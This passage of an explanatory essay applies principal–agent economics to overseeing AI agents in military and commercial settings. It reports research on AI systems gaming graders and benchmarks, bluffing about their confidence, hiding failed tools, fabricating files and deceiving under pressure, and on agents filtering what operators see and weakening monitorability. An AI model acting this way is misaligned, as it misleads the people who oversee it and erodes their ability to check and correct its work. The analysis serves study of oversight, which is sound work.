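These figures are based on an opponent that attacks careful and careless agents alike. An opponent might instead concentrate on the agents that harm it most. If it stopped half of the careful agent's successes and left the careless agent alone, the careful agent would fail 55% of the time and the careless one 50%. A failure would then be slight evidence that the agent is careful, and an operator who dismissed agents for failing would dismiss careful agents at a higher rate than careless ones.

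### The informativeness principle

If results are this ambiguous, an operator will want other evidence. In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström, in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out which extra signals a principal should use in a contract. According to his informativeness principle, a signal is worth using if, and only if, it carries information about the agent's action that the result does not already carry. Write x for the result, y for the signal and a for the action. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits into

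f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a),

because the action then appears only in the factor that leaves out y. Once the principal knows the result, the signal adds nothing.

Holmström studied pay for hidden actions, but the same reasoning applies to judging an agent's type. It also shows why a signal the agent can't influence, such as evidence about the opponent, can still help the operator judge the agent. Suppose the operator learns from a recovered log whether the opponent stopped the mission. If the opponent did not, the failure was the agent's own, and the chance that the agent is careless returns to 56%. If the opponent stopped a mission that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance drops to 12%, the same as after a success.

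This depends on the log being genuine. An opponent who can fake the signs of interference can make a careless agent look unlucky, and an agent designed to destroy itself after a mission leaves no log. The reasoning that a model writes down as it works is another possible signal, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The agent's own report is an even weaker signal if the agent can slant it in its own favor.

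### The multitask problem

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent with several tasks that compete for its attention. The principal can measure only some of them. If the agent earns a bonus for a measured task, it gives up some of that bonus when it spends time on the others, so it shifts effort away from them. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the best contract may have weak incentives or none. The principal can also assign measured and unmeasured tasks to different agents, so that a strong incentive for the measured tasks does not draw effort from the unmeasured ones.

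The operator of a network-defence agent can count the alerts it closes, but not the hours it spends searching for intruders who have set off no alarm. Rewarding the agent for closed alerts would shift its computing resources from this searching to the alerts, making those intruders less likely to be found.

Since language models barely respond to promises of pay, this diversion is more likely to happen in training, when a provider rewards a model for its score on graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes Hacker Opus, a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on the worst such tasks they could find, many of which were faulty and rewarded cheating. The model cheated on benchmarks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist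 plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. An operator who stressed to such a model that its results would count could therefore prompt the very behaviour they most wanted to avoid.

Models differ greatly in how readily they game a score. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often models did so without completing the assigned task, and found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Choosing the right model may therefore help an operator more than refining the measure. These rates come from test scenarios, though, so the earlier doubts about tests apply to them too.

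### Contested logistics

An agent supplying an army under attack faces both the multitask problem and an opponent. Waller (2026), in *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility*, describes an autonomous convoy carrying ammunition to a dispersed unit. Its routing software gives priority to the vehicles' survival and picks a longer, safer road. Before the convoy arrives, the unit's stock drops below a set level and triggers a second request, which pulls trucks from another mission. Headquarters sees the late convoy and the shortage, but not the decisions that led to them. The fault could lie with the route, the size of the unit's first request, or the rule that put safety above speed.

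Waller, a professor of supply chain management, expects other measures to fail in similar ways. If the army judges each unit by how rarely it runs out of supplies, units will hoard, and the force as a whole will be worse supplied. Buying better equipment also changes behaviour. Commanders who trust autonomous delivery may stop planning for its failure, so an investment that looks good on delivery rates alone can disappoint.

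Waller also argues that the best arrangement depends on the shape of the uncertainty as well as its size. In the Pacific, a supply ship either arrives or is lost with everything aboard. On land in Europe, losses are more likely to come gradually, a few trucks at a time. Waller gives no data, but a calculation supports his argument. Suppose that careful routing gets each vehicle through 90% of the time and careless routing 80%, and that the initial probability that the routing is careless is 20%. The loss of one ship raises that probability to 33%. If the same cargo travels in 100 trucks that face independent risks, and 20 fail to arrive, the probability rises to about 95%.

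Average losses under each kind of routing are the same on land as at sea, but a headquarters can learn far more about the routing from one convoy of 20 trucks than from one ship. It could reasonably judge a truck-routing agent by deliveries, but for ships it would do better to examine how the agent chose the route. If one ambush destroyed all 20 trucks, most of the advantage of judging by deliveries on land would disappear, because the losses would amount to a single event.

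### Contracts for hidden effort

Paying for results works better when the party doing the work is a business that wants money. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (August 2026) model a contractor who uses language models to do a client's work. The contractor privately chooses between a cheap model and a more capable one, and decides how many tokens to use. The client sees only the quality of the answers. Paying by the token would encourage needlessly long work, so the client offers a linear contract, which gives the contractor a fixed share α of the value produced.

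Quality improves with the number of tokens, x, but levels off:

quality = M × (1 − e^(−kx)).

Here M is the highest quality the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the contractor keeps buying tokens until the next one would cost more than the contractor's share of the improvement. It buys none at all unless its share exceeds τ = c ÷ (M × k). Above that level it buys

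x = (1 ÷ k) × ln(α ÷ τ).

As the share grows, the contractor first spends more on the cheap model and then, at a certain threshold, switches to the capable one.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to open models, adding a fixed number of opening tokens that yield no answer. On a set of mathematics problems, two small Llama models had accuracy ceilings of 50% and 82%, and the researchers priced the better one at four times as much per token. The formulas predicted that the contractor would switch to the better model at a share of 37%, raising accuracy from about 47% to 70%. A simple learning program that played the contractor without knowing the curves switched at 41%. For some other pairs of models, no share was high enough to cause a switch, because the more expensive model was not worth its cost.

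The client's best offer for the Llama pair is just enough to make the contractor switch to the better model. It leaves the client with 63% of the value of 70% accuracy, or about 45 points. A client who could verify which model the contractor used would insist on the better one, offer only 23%, and keep about 49 points. The 4-point difference is an agency cost of the hidden choice of model.

Suppose we add an opponent who ruins half of the correct work at random before the client can use it. A given share now earns the contractor half as much, so the threshold doubles to about 73%. Paying that share would leave the client with about 9 points, while the cheap model, at its best share of 19%, leaves about 16. The client therefore settles for the cheap model, even though the better one would still produce more value after costs. The opponent then faces a less accurate model without having interfered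 with either one.

Sreenivas and Larson also assume that the client can check quality at no cost. That is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers, but an operator may never learn whether a boat that turned back in the dark was a raider.

### Rare and catastrophic results

Pay for results is weakest against disasters. Suppose that a careful agent causes a disaster on one mission in a million, a careless agent causes one on one mission in 100,000, and there is a 20% chance that a given agent is careless. After 1,000 missions without a disaster, that chance falls only to 19.9%. A single disaster would raise it from 20% to 71%, but only after the harm was done.

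A penalty for disasters is meant to work in advance, by making the contractor careful. To do so, it must exceed what carelessness saves divided by the risk that carelessness adds. If skipping a check saves $100 a mission and raises the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, the penalty must be more than

$100 ÷ 0.000009 ≈ $11 million.

A small firm would go bankrupt before paying that penalty in full. The part it could never pay does not deter it, so a larger penalty would not help.

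Penalties are even less effective against the AI agent itself. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that operators usually create such agents for one task and then discard them, which leaves no agent to punish. They propose using software to limit the tokens, calls to other programs, money and time an agent can use while it works, and to end the task as soon as it exhausts any of them. They cite a team whose agents spent eleven days stuck asking one another for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. A spending limit would have stopped that on the first day, but it would not stop a patrol vessel from ramming a fishing boat ten minutes after leaving port. Preventing that requires a limit on what the vessel may do, which the operator has to set before there are any results to judge.

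## False and inflated reports

Operators often have to act on reports from an agent that alone has seen the facts, and the agent may be better able to achieve its objective if the operator believes something untrue. When the link to the patrol vessel came back after forty minutes, for example, the commander had little to go on except the agent's account of a fast boat without lights. Limits on the vessel's movements could have kept it out of trouble, but they would not have helped headquarters find out whether the boat existed.

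Economists call such reports cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them on receipt.

### How much a biased agent can convey

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through when the better-informed party wants a somewhat different action from the one who decides. In the simplest version of their model, the state of the world is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the strait, 0 could stand for a harmless fishing boat and 1 for a raider about to attack. The agent sees θ and sends a report. The commander then chooses a response a, on the same scale, and wants it to match the state. The agent wants a response that is higher by b, which is its bias:

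commander's loss = (a − θ)²

agent's loss = (a − θ − b)².

Suppose b is 0.1 and the commander believes whatever number the agent reports. An agent that sees 0.4 will report 0.5, because that produces the response it prefers. A commander who knows about the bias will subtract 0.1, but an agent that foresees the subtraction will add 0.2. Each further correction leads to more exaggeration, so no exact scale of reports is stable.

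A coarse report can. Let "low" mean that the state is below some cutoff t, and "high" that it is above. The commander's best response to each word is the middle of its interval, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". An agent that sees a state exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise agents just to one side of it would switch. Its preferred response, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses on offer:

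t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The commander responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An agent at the cutoff would prefer 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses.

Within an interval, the commander's average squared loss is the width squared divided by 12. Weighting each interval by its probability, which is also its width, gives

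(0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.031.

Without a report, the commander would always choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. The two-word report removes about 63% of that loss.

The same indifference condition applies at every boundary between messages, and it makes each interval wider than the one below it by 4b. At a bias of 0.1, three intervals would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8. These add up to more than 1 even if w is zero, so three messages are not possible. In general, n messages are possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, derives this limit step by step. With two messages, the lower interval has zero width at a bias of 0.25, so the report conveys no information.

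| Agent's bias | Messages that survive | Commander's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

Of the two surviving words, "low" is more useful because it places the state within a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. A commander whose agent leans towards strong responses should therefore learn more from an all-clear than from an alarm. The words are only a convention, and Dean remarks that the names of football teams would work as well. An operator therefore has to learn what "high" means from how an agent uses it.

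These losses are also the smallest possible with cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that there is always another equilibrium in which the agent's reports are unrelated to the facts and the commander ignores them, so the agent has no reason to make them informative.

The agent also loses from this. Its expected loss equals the commander's plus b², or about 0.041 in the example. If it always told the truth and the commander always believed it, it would lose only 0.01. It would therefore do better to commit to honesty before seeing anything, but once it has seen the boat, it is tempted to exaggerate. People have few ways to make such a commitment. A provider might be able to make an AI agent honest through training, but the operator would still need evidence that the training had worked.

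The model assumes that the commander knows the bias and that the agent anticipates the commander's reaction, but an AI agent may not anticipate it. If the agent always adds 0.1 to the true value, the commander can subtract 0.1 and recover the truth almost everywhere. The loss in the table arises only when the agent adjusts its reports to allow for the correction.

### Asking better questions

A commander who must rely on a biased agent can sometimes learn more by asking it to compare options. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants only to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller only praises the goods, the buyer learns nothing and buys half the time. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is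 better, so the buyer can believe that comparison, and the chance of a sale rises to two-thirds.

In the same way, a patrol agent that always wants a stronger response might exaggerate the danger from every contact and still rank two contacts correctly, but only if it doesn't care which one the commander pursues. Wolitzky doubts whether this honesty is robust, because even a slight preference between the options could determine what the agent says.

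A second agent that has seen the same facts also helps deter false reports. If the commander can threaten to respond to any disagreement between their reports in a way both agents dislike, telling the truth becomes an equilibrium. This works less well when the agents are two copies of one model watching through the same camera, because the opponent can fool both with one trick, so that their false reports agree.

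An unreliable channel can even improve communication. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, recall Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or never left, and this doubt makes the sender willing to release it in a situation where they would not send a message that was sure to arrive. Blume and colleagues prove that a small rate of random errors can help at almost every level of bias in the model above. The gain is small at a bias of 0.1, where an error rate of 1% allows a third message and reduces the commander's loss from 0.0308 to about 0.0300. The gain also depends on errors being random, whereas an opponent jamming a link will try to choose which messages get lost.

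If the operator keeps the decision, the surest improvement is to make reports checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which an agent can withhold information but cannot lie. A sensor log that the agent cannot alter moves its reporting partway from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure, though the agent may still choose which parts to show.

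### The Confidence Game

Many agents have a simpler bias than one toward strong responses. They, or the companies behind them, gain whenever the operator gives them work. Such an agent benefits from being given work whatever the facts are, so its assurances would be worthless in a single encounter. They can have some value if some agents may be honest and the agent stands to gain from being hired again.

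*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation over two rounds. In each round the operator has a task worth 1. Doing it without the agent takes effort worth 0.50 and always succeeds, which leaves the operator with 0.50. Handing it to the agent costs a fee of 0.10, which the agent receives even if it fails.

Tasks are easy or hard, and only the agent knows which. It succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so delegating an easy task is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 to the operator, and delegating a hard one is worth only 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The operator wants to delegate when the chance of success is above 60%, so if the agent reported honestly, the operator would delegate only the easy tasks.

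The agent has two hidden traits, ability and honesty. 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent, but only 20% are for a less able one. An honest agent reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The operator sees whether the agent succeeded only after delegating, so if the operator keeps the task, nobody finds out how the agent would have done.

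Arghal and colleagues find no equilibrium in which strategic agents report honestly. If operators expected every agent to be truthful, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation when it failed. Strategic agents would therefore start to bluff, and the operators' expectation would be wrong.

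Bluffing doesn't necessarily destroy trust. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, half of all agents are honest, and every strategic agent always claims high confidence. Two-thirds of confident reports come from easy tasks, so the agent succeeds 62% of the time after such a report, which is just enough for the operator to delegate. If only 30% of agents are honest, the figure falls to 56%, and the operator does everything alone, so honest agents lose their work too.

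How often an agent bluffs depends on what a failure would cost it. If its reputation is good enough to survive one, it bluffs on every hard task. If a single failure would lose it the next job, it compares the fee it can have now with an 85% chance of losing the next one. With a weight of δ on the present round and 1 − δ on the next, it bluffs every time if

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

that is, if δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. Greater trust can make this worse, because an operator who trusts the agent is readier to put a failure down to bad luck.

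In a contested setting, the operator may not learn the result even after delegating. If the operator sees only half of the outcomes, and unseen failures don't reduce trust, the chance that a bluff loses the agent its next fee falls from 85% to 42.5%. The threshold for bluffing every time then drops from 0.46 to about 0.30. An agent designed to report as little as possible and then destroy itself would have almost no record to protect.

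Agents can also report too little confidence. An agent that expects to fail can protect its record by getting turned down, since the operator learns nothing from a task the agent never gets, but an honest low report is usually enough for that. Reporting low confidence on an easy task pays only if the operator treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. The operator would in effect have to believe that agents say "high" about tasks they want to avoid and "low" about tasks they want. This belief can't hold when honest agents are common, because they say "high" only when they are confident and "low" only when they are not. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents under-report in equilibrium only if the operator thinks fewer than half of all agents are honest.

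### A model told to be strategic

Arghal and colleagues then gave the strategic agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. Across about 4,000 trials, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It reported 98% of the easy tasks correctly, so the experiment could not test the theory of under-reporting.

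The incentive came from the prompt, in which the researchers told the model that it was a strategic agent of high ability, that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its own payoff. Reporting every hard task honestly would often have meant disobeying these instructions. The result therefore shows how a model behaves once it has such an incentive, but not whether agents in ordinary use have one. The bluffing rate also varied with the prompt's wording, and the 56% was the lowest rate reported, while other versions produced rates of up to 86%.

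Within the role, the model's choices were fairly consistent with its expectations. The researchers asked what it expected to earn from each possible report, and when the two amounts differed, it chose the report with the higher amount 95% of the time. It bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated how much the operator trusted it. Where the operator was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model estimated the chance at only 68% on average.

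Arghal and colleagues calculated how the measured behaviour would affect an ideal operator, without testing human operators. An operator who believed the reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegating to an honest agent. Knowing about the bluffing would recover only 29% of that loss. The other 71% could not be recovered because the reports no longer contained the necessary information.

In a simplified case, 50 of 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard, and every agent reports at the measured rates. The operator receives about 77 confident reports, 49 from easy tasks and 28 from hard ones. The chance of success after a confident report is then just under 60%. An operator who trusts the reports would delegate all 77 tasks and end up slightly worse off than with no agent. An operator who knows the success rate would see that confident reports are too unreliable to justify delegating and do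 all 100 tasks alone, which avoids the loss but gains nothing from the agent. The operator can't correct these reports by subtracting a fixed amount, as one could with a thermometer that reads two degrees high, because the agent uses the same word for easy and hard tasks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When asked plainly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. In the game, where the prompt again told it to be strategic, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When it claimed to be at least 90% sure, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

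### Concealed failures

Agents also misreport without any instruction to pursue their own gain. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on organisations, where subordinates hide bad news from their superiors. They define it as occurring when someone who has seen only the agent's final report judges that the agent achieved its goal, but someone who has seen everything the agent did judges that it failed. The definition doesn't require intention to deceive.

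Researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something ordinary had gone wrong. In the first group of tasks, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but the tool for opening the file was broken, which an honest agent would report. GPT-4.1 did best, failing to disclose the problem in 27.5% of cases. Kimi-k2 failed to disclose it in 97.5%, and the average was 62.5%. Agents did somewhat worse when the file opened but did not contain the answer.

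In another group, the right file was unreadable but a similarly named one was next to it. On average, agents used the substitute without mentioning it in 54% of cases. When the researchers asked for a document that did not exist online, agents invented one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if anything in its answer or its file hinted that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often invented files but consistently labelled them, so its rate of undisclosed fabrication was zero.

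The operator's instructions affected how often the models concealed problems. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Dropping that requirement cut one DeepSeek model's rate of concealment from 87.5% to 47.5% and also lowered the rates of two other models. Explicitly telling the three models not to guess and to report any problem reduced their rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. Military reporting forms often have fixed fields. A form with a box for the number of vessels sighted but none for "camera not working" would encourage the concealment that Guo and colleagues measured.

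These models are now obsolete. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about newer ones. It tested nine models, including GPT 5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Each of its 1,532 pairs of tasks has a neutral version and a version that contains an inducement to deceive, with the same facts, files and tools in both. There were four kinds of inducement: pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline could mean replacement; an incentive, such as a better ranking; an opportunity, such as a system that accepts the agent's word that it has reviewed a file; and a conflict between goals, such as an order to preserve a conclusion that new evidence contradicts.

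| Type of task | Average rate, neutral | Average rate, induced | Range across models, induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting evidence | 10% | 51% | 27% to 81% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% | 11% to 68% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31% | 87% | 48% to nearly 100% |

The neutral rates for tool use, between 2% and 24%, are far below the concealment rates that Guo and colleagues found. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to measure progress, but it suggests that newer models disclose a plain failure more often when nothing pushes them to hide it. Good behaviour in neutral conditions did not reliably predict good behaviour when models were induced to deceive. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral cases and almost all induced ones.

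Coding tasks had the lowest average rate of deception under inducement. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because tests can expose a false claim about code, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived more often in coding than in tool use.

Incentives produced the most deception in tool use for eight of the nine models. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which promises of money or a favoured cause did not improve models' work. The explanation may be that mentioning a reward shows how badly somebody wants a finished result, and a model can make its work look finished by changing a few words, which is easier than doing better work. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation.

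Military operations routinely combine all four inducements: time is short, success brings rewards, headquarters can check little, and orders conflict. Xu and colleagues tested combined inducements on only one model, Claude Opus 5, and found that it deceived less as they added more. Its deception rate in tool use fell from 59% with one inducement to 19% with four, while its rate of open refusal rose from 24% to 57%. The added inducements may have made the manipulation obvious. An operator would usually prefer a refusal to a false report, though a refusal in the middle of a mission also causes problems.

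### What an opponent adds to the error

An opponent can fill an operator's desk with false reports without changing the agent's honesty at all. It only has to make the agent fail more often. Suppose that an agent reports every success truthfully and conceals some share of its failures. The chance that a report of success is false is then

(failure rate × share concealed) ÷ (success rate + failure rate × share concealed).

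Xu and colleagues reported deception in tool use at rates of 10% in neutral conditions and 51% under inducement, and these rates can be used as a proxy for the share concealed.

| Share of missions that fail | False "successes", 10% concealed | False "successes", 51% concealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% | 34% |

An operator who measured the agent's reliability in peacetime, with working tools and no special pressure, would expect one false success in a hundred. If an opponent jammed half the missions and headquarters pressed for results, the same agent could produce one in three.

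Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported obtaining login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check every result. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic wrote only that the model "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or mistook public information for secrets, so it is unclear how often these errors occurred. The company could see how the group used Claude but not how much time the checking took.

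That checking was a standard agency cost, and here it protected the victims. The case also shows that some false claims are much easier to catch than others. Anyone can check a password by trying it. But if an agent reports that a system holds nothing of interest, the operator can check only by searching the system again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

### Deception, error or habit?

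Anthropic attributed the false claims to hallucination, meaning the model produced them by mistake. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation, while Guo and colleagues' definition covers any report that makes a failure look like a success. The same sentence in a report could fit all three descriptions, but they imply different causes, and an operator needs to know which one applies to prevent the next false report.

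Simple error explains some cases. Guo and colleagues point out that a failed tool often returns only a short line of text, which an agent may treat as a minor glitch and work around. In long tasks, an agent may also lose track of a correction it received much earlier. Xu and colleagues took care to give the agent the relevant facts, but a fact in a model's input can have no influence on what the model writes next. Such lapses could partly explain the high rates in long tasks even under neutral conditions, which exceeded 50% for all three Claude models.

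Error does not explain other cases well. In some of the logs that Guo and colleagues examined, the agent recorded that it had found no dose for a drug, then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. They prefer to explain this as a habit learned in training. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, so a model that lacks the facts still produces something that looks like an answer. Such a habit would explain why a fixed format makes concealment more common and why instructions to admit failure reduce concealment but don't eliminate it.

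The behaviour changes with circumstances, which suggests that it is strategic. In the Confidence Game, the model bluffed more when the prompt gave more weight to the immediate fee, and the increase appeared at about the point that the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation. But the model had been given that objective and had space to work out the payoffs. In DECEPEVAL, every inducement, including weak checking, raised the rate of the behaviour in every model. This would be expected if the agents considered the chance of being caught, but it could also be habit, because a prompt that describes lax checking may suggest that nobody minds about the details.

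An operator can investigate the cause of a false report further by giving the agent the same impossible task in several versions. If a more prominent error message is enough to make the agent disclose the failure, it had probably overlooked the original message. If the agent discloses more often when the form has a space for "could not complete", habit is the more likely cause. If false reports become less frequent only when the agent learns that someone will inspect the log, this suggests that it misreports strategically. However, an agent that suspects a test may behave well in all the versions.

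If an agent files false reports out of habit, the operator can count how often "contact turned away" proves false and discount the phrase, whereas a strategic agent would adapt its reports to the discount. But an opponent can also learn any consistent error. If an opposing navy discovers that the patrol agent reports a completed search even when its camera is blind, it can send a boat through the strait while the camera is blind, and the operator will still receive an all-clear.

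## Control over what the operator sees

An agent that controls what its operator sees can determine what the operator does, even if the agent never lies and has no authority to decide. Suppose forty boats cross the strait in one night and the patrol agent shows the commander only three of them. Everything on the commander's screen may be accurate, and only the commander can order a response, but the commander will do nothing about the other thirty-seven boats.

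### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over what it does. A principal with formal authority can always overrule the agent, but will usually hold back if the agent knows much more and wants broadly similar things, because an uninformed choice could turn out worse.

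In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so nobody wants to pick at random. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project that is best for the principal. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent proposes. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

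(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the patrol agent understands the situation on 90% of nights, and a commander with time to study the raw data understands it on 60%. The agent effectively makes the decision when it understands the situation and the commander doesn't, which is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time. In a crisis, the commander has time to understand the situation independently on only 10% of nights, so the agent's share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, although the commander still signs every order.

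How much this costs depends on how far their aims differ. Let the commander's best choice be worth 100, and let α be the fraction of that value that the commander gets, on average, from the agent's favourite choice. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the commander can expect

100 × [E + (1 − E) × e × α].

| α | Commander informed on 60% of nights | Commander informed on 10% of nights |
|---|---|---|
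| 1 | 96 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 67 | 26 |

A commander who approves an agent's proposals unread because time is short loses little if the agent has the same aims, but can lose more than half the value of their decisions if its aims differ.

Aghion and Tirole show that principals check less when a decision is urgent or when they supervise too many subordinates. They also find that a company can gain by keeping its managers somewhat overloaded, because an agent who expects to be overruled less often has more reason to investigate. The operator of an AI agent probably can't count on that benefit, since language models barely respond to promised rewards. An opponent can also deliberately reduce the time for checking. The other navy can send twenty boats at once, so that the operator has to leave most of the decisions to an agent whose habits that navy has already studied.

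An agent may also have a reason to keep the principal uninformed. In the model, the agent gains from helping the principal investigate only if the principal's favourite choice would give the agent more than a fraction e of what the agent's own favourite would (more than 90% if e is 0.9). A capable agent with somewhat different aims would therefore prefer to make checking difficult. An AI agent could also make checking difficult without any such motive, for instance because its training favoured short summaries.

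### True reports that mislead

An agent can mislead its operator with a false report, such as one stating that a camera detected a weapon when it did not. It can also mislead with true statements, through selection, framing or omission. Selection means choosing which data or options to pass on. Framing means choosing the order, labels and comparisons used to present them. For example, "a one-in-five chance of a raider" and "probably a fishing boat" may both accurately describe the same vessel. Omission means leaving out something the operator needed, such as a warning that the camera was failing.

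An agent can greatly change a commander's estimate by selecting which sensor readings to show, without falsifying any. Suppose that one unlit boat in five is a raider, and that four independent sensors each classify a boat correctly 80% of the time. Two of them classify tonight's boat as a raider and two as harmless. The readings cancel out, and the chance of a raider stays at 20%. But if the agent shows only the two readings that indicate a raider, and the commander assumes there are no others, each one multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 4, a chance of 80%.

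A commander who knew that the agent always showed the two most alarming of the four readings would put the chance at about 57%. That estimate is less wrong but still far from 20%, because the commander cannot tell whether the other two sensors agreed.

An operator who knows what information an agent has can ask for whatever the agent leaves out, or draw an inference from the omission. This is harder when the agent draws on hundreds of sources and the operator doesn't know which of them recorded anything. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed principal can still refuse to approve a proposal until the agent provides verifiable evidence that rules out the worst outcomes. This requirement protects only against dangers the principal has thought of.

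### Automation bias

Automation bias is the human tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine therefore gives a false sense of security. This bias is a fault in how people use a machine, so it can occur even if the machine shows them everything. Selecting what the operator sees misleads careful people too, because they can't find what is missing by studying the screen more closely.

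Automation bias can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents in 2003 in which three people died. The organisation's established practice of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each judged ten aircraft. Part of each picture was hidden, and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the original judgement or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser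 was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it was fully tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. These figures measure reliance on AI but not how much of it was misplaced, because a change could follow either good or bad advice.

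In a follow-up that looked directly at mistakes, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first experiment. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

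Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include cases where participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between them. Training may explain the difference, but the researchers do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did.

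An operator who depends on an agent is worse placed than these participants, who could look at the aircraft themselves. The researchers excluded the harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden, because nobody could have checked the advice. A commander looking at a filtered screen faces much the same problem. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

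### Maven in the war with Iran

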